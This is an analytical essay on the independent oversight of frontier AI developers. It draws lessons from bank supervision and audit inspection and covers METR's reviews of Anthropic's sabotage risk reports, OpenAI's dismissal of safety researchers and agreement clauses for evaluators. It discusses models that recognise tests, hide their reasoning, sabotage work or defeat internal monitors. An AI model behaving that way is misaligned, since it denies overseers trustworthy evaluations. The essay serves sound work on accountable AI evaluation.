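Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to resident supervisors is apt in one respect. Both see an organisation's daily work and can ask about a decision before anyone has tidied up the record of it. They differ mostly in what they can do with what they learn.

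| Feature | Resident bank supervisor | Embedded evaluator in 2026 | How an evaluator could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | The law | The company's invitation | A fixed term that the company cannot cut short, or a law |
| Right to see records | Can demand them | Depends on the agreement | A list of guaranteed records and staff, with refusals made public |
| Secure income | Compulsory fees or public money | Donations, free computing power and perhaps fees | A common fund |
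| Power to force a change | Orders and fines | None | Only a law |
| Freedom to publish | Little, as most findings are confidential | Public reports with redactions | Already has part of it |

Bank supervisors can fine a bank or order it to stop a practice, but they must leave criminal cases to prosecutors, so Gyges overstates their powers in saying that they will send bank employees to prison. A bank cannot respond to a fine or an order by asking the supervisor to leave. It also cannot punish a harsh examiner by withholding fees, because the law requires banks to pay the fees that provide most of the OCC's funding.

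None of this made the OCC react when JPMorgan sent it the emails about its new risk model. Legal powers are no use to a supervisor who doesn't ask questions, and embedded evaluators may be better at asking them. They chose this work because they worry about what the models might do, and they have a narrow subject and the skills to pursue it. But they can grow used to their hosts, as supervisors can, especially if they share an office for years. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Rotating evaluators between companies would also help.

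Embedded evaluators do better than supervisors only in publishing their findings. American bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, and the public learned what the OCC had received from JPMorgan largely because a Senate subcommittee investigated. Supervisors can work without publicity because they can act in private. An evaluator that cannot give orders depends on readers to put pressure on the company, so each redaction reduces its already limited influence.

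A developer could fix part of this now, without a new law. It could guarantee evaluators access for two years, say, and promise to explain publicly if it ended the arrangement early. It could also let them give the unredacted report to a government institute whose staff can keep secrets, so that someone outside the company could check whether the evidence supported the conclusion without revealing anything to rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI would give up some control, and officials might leak or misunderstand what they read, but the companies already trust government institutes with details of their safeguards.

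Only legislation, such as the FRONTIER Act, can give the government the power to stop a dangerous model. An evaluator working inside the company would be well placed to notice when the government needed to use that power. But the developer would still choose and pay its licensed verifier, which a bank cannot do with its supervisor.

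## Reporting findings and getting them acted on

A team working inside Anthropic can find a serious fault and still change nothing. JPMorgan's validators documented defects in the bank's new risk model, but nobody completed the plans to fix them. An evaluator's agreement with a developer can settle in advance who may edit the report, who must read it and who fixes the faults it describes. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best example so far, because METR published the terms it worked under as well as its conclusions.

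### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was released in October 2025 as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day. In March 2026 it published a *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May it published a *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on whether that model could take over scientific research.

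| Review | What Anthropic showed METR | Where METR agreed | Where METR disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Risk of sabotage is very low | The model may recognise tests, or hide simple bad reasoning, more easily than Anthropic allowed |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible | Tests are weak if the model recognises them; little evidence on the limits of its abilities |
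| May 2026, Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, internal review, some results on the pace of research | Risk from automated research is very low | Anthropic's evidence does not establish this |

The May disagreement was mostly about a survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all 16 could have chosen it even if they put the chance at 40 per cent.

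Five of the 16 participants did not initially answer that the model fell below the threshold. Three thought the replacement likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with only these five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

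METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests and partly because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. If METR had only had Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer working before the release would not have had the evidence from those months of public use.

### What changed after the reviews

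The most valuable change came in 2025, after Anthropic told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's visible reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody outside the company could have caught that error by querying the model.

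Many other objections disappeared between drafts. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. In March 2026, METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues after Anthropic revised its text. These counts are a poor measure of safety, because a company can often satisfy a reviewer by making a claim more modest, which makes the report more accurate without changing the model.

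METR raised some objections more than once. In October 2025 it said that Opus 4 might recognise tests, which it called a significant issue, and in March 2026 it raised the same issue about Opus 4.6. In 2025 it also recommended finding better ways to establish what future models cannot do, and in March 2026 it complained that the main evidence on this was the staff survey. Either Anthropic had not dealt with these points or its efforts had not been enough.

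The record does not show whether other recommendations were acted on. In March METR advised Anthropic to monitor close to 100 per cent of its use of the coding agent Claude Code, instead of 10 per cent, but the three reviews do not establish whether it did. In May METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey count. In the second version METR withdrew two objections before seeing the corrections, though METR (2026) advised readers to rely on the original. Neither version confirms that Anthropic made the corrections.

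Nothing in the three reviews indicates that Anthropic delayed, restricted or withdrew a model because of them. All three concerned models already on sale. METR never used its most serious label, "critical", which it reserves for a fault that would make it reject the main conclusion.

### Who may stop or edit a report

Anthropic could entirely block publication of either of the 2026 reviews above. This kind of veto may persuade a nervous company to share more in a first trial, before the two sides have agreed what counts as secret. But readers never learn of vetoed reports, so the published ones may be a flattering selection. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have asked why if none had appeared.

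METR wanted to limit the company to redactions, and got that limit in its later agreement. Adan and colleagues cite a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, under which evaluators should control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. A company can still correct factual errors under such a rule.

The security and commercial reasons for limiting an evaluator's access also justify keeping some details out of a public report. Software researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish the details. An AI evaluator could do the same, while disclosing immediately that a flaw exists and how serious it is. Some flaws in models have no quick fix, so the evaluator and the company should also agree on what happens if the deadline passes without one.

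METR judged Anthropic's own redactions by four criteria:

1. what kind of material the company cut, and how much;
2. whether the stated reason was true;
3. whether the company's interest outweighed the public's;
4. whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements.

When a reviewer describes what kind of material was redacted, readers can tell whether they are missing technical details or part of the argument. In March, METR examined five of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, though one of these was only commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. METR also reworded one of its minor objections to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from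 its predecessor, and told readers it had done so.

This procedure covers only text that somebody wrote and then cut. A company can avoid a visible redaction by leaving a fact out of the draft. The May report had no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

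### Stating what nobody checked

Reviewers at the Federal Reserve often left the limits of their work out of their validation reports because the template had no place for them. An evaluation agreement can require the report to have a place for these limits and bar the developer from deleting what the evaluator writes there.

An evaluator's report works best if it separates what the evaluator tested, what it accepted on the developer's word, and what it requested but did not get. METR did some of this in 2025. It wrote that it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into newer models. In May it added that it lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to judge whether AI research is a good early warning for other fields.

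An evaluator can use a limitations section to protect itself from criticism, listing so many routine caveats that readers miss the important one. Each limitation should therefore come with the conclusion it weakens. Occasionally a limitation is confidential, for example when it would reveal that a company does not monitor a certain system. The evaluator can then describe it in general terms and give the details to a government institute.

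### A recipient who can delay the release

Suppose an evaluator reports a fault two days before a launch, and such reports have been right one time in four. A week's delay would cost the developer $10 million. If the fault is real, releasing the model will do $200 million of damage, of which $20 million falls on the developer and the rest on other people. The expected damage is $50 million, so the delay is worth its cost. But the developer's own expected loss is $5 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so a manager who considers only the developer's losses will launch.

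The evaluator's findings therefore need to go to someone responsible for more than the launch. The manager of the model's team can respond fastest and knows the system best, but has the most to lose from a delay. A board committee has more authority but less technical knowledge, and may see the findings too late. A regulator can act on harm to people outside the company, but only if the law lets it stop a release. A company may also share less with an evaluator who reports to the government.

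A suitable oversight body is not enough if it stays passive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may request an outside review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, and says he would request one for the next report at the latest.

A workable rule would pause the release after a critical finding for up to ten business days, or until the committee answers in writing. The committee could overrule the evaluator but would have to sign its reasons. This would make managers take critical findings seriously. It would also give them a strong motive to press the evaluator to downgrade a finding to "significant", so the evaluator alone should choose the label. An evaluator who keeps raising false alarms will soon have no agreements renewed, which gives the developer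 some protection, perhaps too much.

### An owner, a date and a second test

Every finding the developer accepts needs a deadline and a named person with the authority and budget to fix it. If a team is named instead, each member can assume that another is dealing with it. If the developer decides to leave a fault unfixed, somebody should sign off on that decision and set a date to reconsider it. This is often the honest choice, because some faults have no known fix. For example, nobody yet knows how to stop a model from recognising tests.

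Someone also has to check that reported weaknesses have been fixed. After attacks by METR and Redwood Research exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, OpenAI said it had patched those affecting the live system, but METR had not evaluated that claim (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026). OpenAI may well have fixed them, but repeating the same attacks for a day or two would have given outsiders a better reason to believe it. An agreement made before the evaluation starts can reserve time for this.

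### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Much of what an evaluator needs to know is unwritten, such as which test the staff distrust or which warning a manager ignored. In 2025 METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether theirs would differ. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. METR noticed no substantial inconsistency, but it had interviewed only one volunteer by the time it published.

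Employees will take part only if they think it is safe, and events at OpenAI have made that harder to believe. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigation.

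OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published what the three researchers did.

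The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason for the dismissal orally, never in writing, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

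Later in October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts. The company has a fair interest in knowing what information is shared outside it, and messages that delete themselves prevent that. But OpenAI has had every opportunity to say what rule, if any, the METR contact broke. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a manager who resents an employee's candour may look harder for a breach.

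The effect on evaluators is the same whoever is right. An OpenAI employee who reads both statements doesn't know which conversations with METR are safe, so the prudent response is to have fewer. The researchers wrote that their dismissals might be used to justify ending OpenAI's work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR in November. It also restricted whom Apollo may talk to freely, though nobody has shown that the two events are connected.

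A company can protect its secrets without this uncertainty. It can list the subjects its staff may discuss with named evaluators, provide a private channel for those discussions, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within the list. If it wants to discipline someone over contact with an evaluator, it can give written reasons to someone outside management who can reverse the decision. If OpenAI had a good answer to Korbak, these measures would have let outsiders believe it.

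### Testers who have no agreement

Most people who test AI models have no contract with the developer. They may break its terms of service just by trying to make a chatbot misbehave, and Adan and colleagues note that they risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that developers commit to a two-part safe harbour. The legal part is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and responsibly disclose what they find. The technical part protects their accounts, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers, and by explaining any suspension and offering a fair appeal.

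To keep out criminals who call themselves researchers, a safe harbour can exclude anyone who harms real people, steals data or publishes a dangerous recipe, and an outside body can check who is applying. The harder problem is that a company's filters check only the request, so a tester who asks for a poison recipe looks the same as a poisoner until somebody investigates.

Companies now protect or pay for some outside testing. Many had already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, but biased or dangerous answers often don't count as security flaws. Since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid approved testers to break their models' safeguards. These programmes find real faults, but the company decides who takes part and what they may reveal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published safe-harbour terms for AI research that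 its customers can adopt. Testers still have to find out whether a developer has adopted them, and for which tests.

Since January, whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 have prohibited frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if those employees report a serious danger or a breach of the act. The report has to go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who told METR the same thing might not be protected, and METR's own staff are not the developer's employees.

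European Union law is broader. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it extends to contractors and their staff. It still directs people first to an internal channel or an authority, and protects public disclosure only in certain cases, such as imminent danger or an authority's failure to act. Neither law replaces a clause that lets employees talk to an evaluator, because most of what an evaluator wants to hear is employees' doubts, such as whether a number can be trusted, rather than evidence of a crime.

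### A sample agreement, clause by clause

The left-hand column contains clauses from an invented draft that a developer might send to an evaluator. The deadlines are suggestions. An evaluator that can't win every point should hold out for the first and fourth rows, because those two would at least let it tell the public what the other clauses prevented.

| Clause in the draft | What is wrong with it | Better clause |
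|---|---|---|
| The evaluator may publish with the company's written consent. | The company can bury a bad result. | The evaluator may publish 30 days after sending the company its report. The company may correct facts and request cuts, but not change conclusions. |
| The company may remove sensitive information. | "Sensitive" can mean embarrassing. | The company may cut only attack details, trade secrets, personal data and legally privileged text. The evaluator marks each cut and may say whether it affects a conclusion. |
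| The evaluator will keep all vulnerabilities confidential. | The company has no reason to hurry. | The evaluator reports at once that a flaw exists and how serious it is. Details wait 90 days, or longer if a named government institute agrees that they remain dangerous. |
| The report will describe the tests performed. | Readers cannot see what is missing. | The report also lists what the evaluator took on trust and what it requested but did not get. The company may not delete this list. |
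| The company will share the report with relevant teams. | Nobody has to make a decision. | The board's safety committee gets the unedited report on the same day as management. |
| The company retains sole discretion over release dates. | The launch can come before anyone reads the findings. | A critical finding pauses the release for up to ten business days, or until the committee replies in writing with reasons. |
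| The company will consider all recommendations. | It can consider them forever. | Within ten business days the company names an owner and a date for each finding, or signs a decision to accept the risk. The evaluator re-tests repairs. |
| The company's liaison will arrange all staff contact. | Management learns who complained. | Staff may speak privately to the evaluator about anything within the agreed scope. |
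| Employees remain bound by company confidentiality policies. | Any useful conversation may be a sacking offence. | The company will not punish good-faith disclosures to the evaluator within scope. An independent person reviews any disciplinary case that involves such contact. |
| The evaluator will comply with the terms of service. | Those terms may forbid the tests. | The company authorises the agreed tests, and will not sue over them or suspend accounts because of them. |
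| Either party may end this agreement at any time. | The company can leave when the results turn bad. | The agreement runs for a fixed term. If the company ends it early, the evaluator may say so and publish its findings to date. |

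## How to judge a validation and check the validators

Most people who rely on a validation had no say in the agreement behind it. They receive a finished report and have to decide how far to trust it. The ten questions below are ordered roughly from most to least revealing, though the order is a judgement. A bad answer to one question can outweigh good answers to all the others.

1. What result would have counted as a failure? The best evidence is a test plan or contract dated before the first result. Readers should worry if the validator calls a model "acceptable" without defining what would have been unacceptable, or if someone moved the threshold after testing began.
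2. Did the validator test the version people now use? The version number, filters and connected tools in the report should match the release notes. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which an unchanged model becomes riskier because someone relaxes a filter or adds a tool. A report that names only a product is a bad sign.
3. What changed afterwards? Look for a delayed release, a restricted use or a repair that the validator re-tested. It is worrying if the developer only reworded its claims.
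4. What did the validator request and not get? There should be a list. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. The worst answer is a clean verdict on something the validator could not examine.
5. Which results did the validator produce itself? Every important number needs an origin. If the main conclusion depends on the developer's figures, the reader is mostly trusting the developer.
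6. Who could edit or block the report? The terms of the agreement answer this, and earlier drafts answer it better. Silence about the terms is a reason for suspicion.
7. Would the tests have caught a fault that was certainly there? A validator can show this by running them on a model with a known fault. Some tests cannot detect the fault at all, and their results are worthless however carefully someone ran them.
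8. Who chose and paid the validator, and what does it hope to get next? A statement that there are no conflicts of interest means little unless readers know what the staff had to declare.
9. How often has this validator failed anyone? "Never" is worrying only after enough reviews. If one model in five is bad, a perfect validator still has a 33 per cent chance of meeting no bad ones in its first five reviews (0.8 to the power of 5). After 20 reviews the chance is about 1 per cent.
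10. Could someone else repeat the work? That requires saved inputs, outputs and scoring rules, and a copy of the tested model. This question comes last because a bad test can be perfectly repeatable.

### Three validations compared

The table applies the questions to JPMorgan's approval of its trading-risk model in 2012, the New York hiring audit that used random scores, and METR's May 2026 review of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research.

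| Question | JPMorgan | New York hiring audit | METR on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Failure defined? | None on record; managers had planned on approval | No; the law sets no minimum ratio | Partly; in Anthropic's staff survey, a 49 per cent chance still counted as "unlikely" |
| 2. Right version? | No; the bank later found a component nobody had reviewed | No; the scores did not come from the tool | Probably; the model was already on sale |
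| 3. What changed? | Nothing until the losses | Nothing known | Anthropic was to correct a survey count; no known change to the model |
| 4. What was missing? | Data for proper back-testing | Real applicants' scores | Full records of follow-up talks with staff |
| 5. Validator's own results? | A few; no comparison with the old model | Ratios calculated from invented data | Some tests, alongside Anthropic's evidence |
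| 6. Who could edit or block? | Managers pressed for speed; reviewers recorded the defects | The employer could withhold it | Anthropic could block it, as METR disclosed |
| 7. Able to catch a known fault? | The skipped comparison might have | No | Doubtful for the survey, which collected opinions |
| 8. Who chose and paid? | The bank, which employed the reviewers | The employer | Anthropic agreed to it; METR takes no cash but uses models free |
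| 9. Record of failing anyone? | Unknown | Unknown | No "critical" finding in three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| 10. Repeatable? | Barely; staff typed data into spreadsheets | Yes, but pointless | Not by outsiders, who cannot see the internal evidence |

The hiring audit fails on the second question alone, since nobody can find bias in a tool without looking at its output. JPMorgan's reviewers worked outside the trading business, so they had a respectable answer to the eighth question, but they had bad answers to most of the others.

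METR's column is the hardest to interpret. Several answers are unflattering, but readers know them only because METR published its terms and doubts. A more secretive evaluator would have left more answers blank, so a blank should count against a report at least as much as an admitted weakness.

### Levels of assurance

Comparing several reports requires a common scale. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

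| Level | What the auditor gets | What a good verdict supports | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | No glaring fault in one system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, logs, incident records and staff | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Faults elsewhere; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
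| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and the right to examine anything | A conclusion about the whole company is very likely true | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including of the hardware | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

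The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as the highest level in current practice and stated that the top two levels might become feasible during 2027 with heavy investment.

The levels are a proposal without legal force, but they help classify real evaluations. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic and added a few tests over ten business days, was at about AAL-1. For its November assessment, METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on computing and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That assessment was closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered only the pace of research, so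 it cannot support a verdict on Anthropic's overall safety.

The scale measures an auditor's access better than its independence. It requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, so a developer may still pay its own auditor at the two levels anyone can reach today. A developer could also advertise its level as if it were a grade, but AAL-2 describes how thorough the audit was, and an audit at that level could still find serious problems.

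### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, covers the conditions evaluators work under and comes with a checklist. It says that evaluators should control their own work and disclose their conflicts of interest, and that the developer should have no organisational or financial control over them.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter, extends these ideas to evaluators working inside companies. Under its conditions, these evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should be open about their methods, their access and the terms of the evaluation. Companies should let them publish their disagreements with each other and with staff.

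METR fills in the AEF-1 checklist for some of its reports. The forum behind the checklist has twelve members, and Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. So the evaluators wrote the rules for their own work. They know best how a developer can obstruct them, but they have less reason to be strict about their own ties.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the standard has many loopholes. The checklist question on employment covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". A contributor to METR's report on four developers' internal models had recently left OpenAI, one of the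 four, and the checklist did not mention it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

AEF-1 also forbids control by the company under evaluation, but not by that company's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines follow a stricter rule. A panellist with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote.

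Bak-Coleman somewhat overstates the case. AEF-1 includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and METR itself reported the job talks in its disclosure section. But a less scrupulous evaluator could answer every specific question truthfully and still omit the most important fact. Asking about the past four years and about pending job offers would fix much of this without excluding anyone, which matters when there are so few experts.

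*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), describes how the forum's members share staff, board members and donors. One member may therefore be a poor choice to check another.

### How American inspectors check financial auditors

Financial auditors have had an outside inspector for over two decades. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Each year, the board inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects most others at least once every three years.

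PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes how inspectors check audits. Inspectors pick some audits at random and others because they look risky, and the audit firm cannot influence the choice. They concentrate on the most complex parts of each audit, read the auditors' working papers and interview the team. If they suspect a fault, the firm can reply in writing before the board decides what to publish.

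Part I.A, the published category that gets the most attention, covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been right, but inspectors often cannot tell because they see only the records the auditor kept and what the company made public. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

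The table shows how often inspectors found a Part I.A fault at the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The figures for the first two years come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected audits with a Part I.A fault | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

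Smaller firms had higher deficiency rates than larger ones. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors look for audits that are likely to have problems, so none of these figures is the share of all audits that are deficient.

### Whether the audits improved

The fall to 8 per cent could mean that audits improved or that inspectors became more lenient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) gives the profession's view, that firms are making meaningful progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is more sceptical. It calculates that a one-year drop this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to 14 or 17 per cent. The board published a study in 2025 explaining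 the previous improvement, but offered no explanation for this one. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The article acknowledges that this is speculation, since the process is confidential.

The calculation shows that luck is an unlikely explanation only if inspectors chose audits the same way in both years. If they picked easier audits in the second year, the rate could fall even if neither the auditors nor the inspectors' standards had changed. The drop also looks less extraordinary next to the 2020 rate of 12 per cent.

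Inspectors had not become lenient with every firm. They faulted about a third of the audits they inspected at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026), and 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they selected (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). So either the largest firms are better, or inspectors treated only those firms more gently.

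Proving that inspection improves audits is just as hard. PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* offers two plausible reasons why it would: audit teams work harder if an inspector may read their files, and firms repair their quality control to keep criticism secret. But deficiency rates are weak evidence of improvement, because the inspectors produce them. A better study would follow the same firms before and after inspectors gained access and compare something inspectors do not control, such as how often the audited companies later corrected their accounts. Such a comparison is possible for China-based firms, which the PCAOB gained access to in 2022.

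The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is weaker than it was. It survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, but its budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, replaced all but one of its members. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that after the chair left in July 2025, the board completed five enforcement cases over audits in the rest of the year, compared with 28 before. With fewer penalties, auditors have less to fear from a bad inspection.

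The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent. There is no evidence that he intervened, and he knows from experience how audits work. He wants inspectors to focus on firms' quality-control systems and to review individual audits mainly to confirm that those systems work (CFO Brew, *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*). Yet the board has proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

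### Good models or a lenient validator

AI validators that rarely fail a model will face suspicion. Suppose a validator reviews 1,000 models and fails 20, all of them bad. If it catches 90 per cent of bad models, there were about 22 and it missed two. If it catches only 20 per cent, there were 100 and it passed 80 of them. The failure rate is 2 per cent in both cases, so the reader also needs to know what share of bad models the validator catches.

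A second party can estimate what share of a validator's passes are wrong by re-checking a random sample of the models that passed, as back-checkers did with factory pollution readings in Gujarat. Where outcomes are known quickly, as with sepsis alerts, the second party can instead track how the passed models perform. Readers can also look for results clustered just inside the limit, which was a sign of false reporting by many auditors in Gujarat.

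A strict validator may pass nearly everyone because developers repair their models during the review, as Brundage and colleagues would allow. In that case, there should be a long list of faults found and fixed, whereas a lenient validator's list will be short or full of changes in wording.

### What inspecting AI validators would take

Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body would free evaluators from relying on developers' money, but it might be reluctant to expose failures by evaluators it had chosen to fund.

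Either body would need evidence to inspect. An evaluator would have to keep its prompts, the model's outputs, the scoring rules, the computing budget, refused requests and every draft. The developer would have to keep the tested version, perhaps for years after withdrawing it from sale. Inspectors would also need the right to read material withheld from the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in November, so an inspector with only the published report could hardly begin checking the work.

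Repeating a test helps only if the inspector has decided beforehand how much two honest evaluators' results may differ. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated one index of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a second evaluator who got 1.3 would not have shown that METR was careless.

Planted faults avoid this difficulty because the inspector knows the right answer. The inspector puts a known fault into some copies of a model, leaves the others alone, and gives them all to the validator without saying which is which. The clean copies expose a validator who catches every fault by condemning every copy. For a bank, the fault could be a spreadsheet error like the one that probably halved JPMorgan's measure of volatility. For a hiring tool, it could be a rule that takes points off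 women's scores, which an auditor using random numbers would miss. For a frontier model, it could be a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise of this kind, but it was meant to compare levels of access, not to grade evaluators.

A few planted faults can't show precisely how often a validator catches faults. A validator who catches all ten could still have a true catch rate as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Catching 30 out of 30 would raise that lower bound above 90 per cent, but at AAL-1 prices, 30 full audits would cost $9 million to $18 million, not counting audits of clean copies. Checking whether the validator notices false entries planted in logs or test results would be cheaper, but would test less of the validator's work. Invented faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, and a deliberately dangerous model needs secure storage.

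Validators, like the models they test, may behave better when they know they are being watched. The inspector should therefore make some tests with planted faults look like ordinary jobs, which requires a developer's help. Suppose a validator catches nine in ten faults when it knows it is being tested, but re-checks show that it misses half the faults in paying clients' systems. The problem is then more likely to be who pays the validator than how skilled it is, so more training is unlikely to help.
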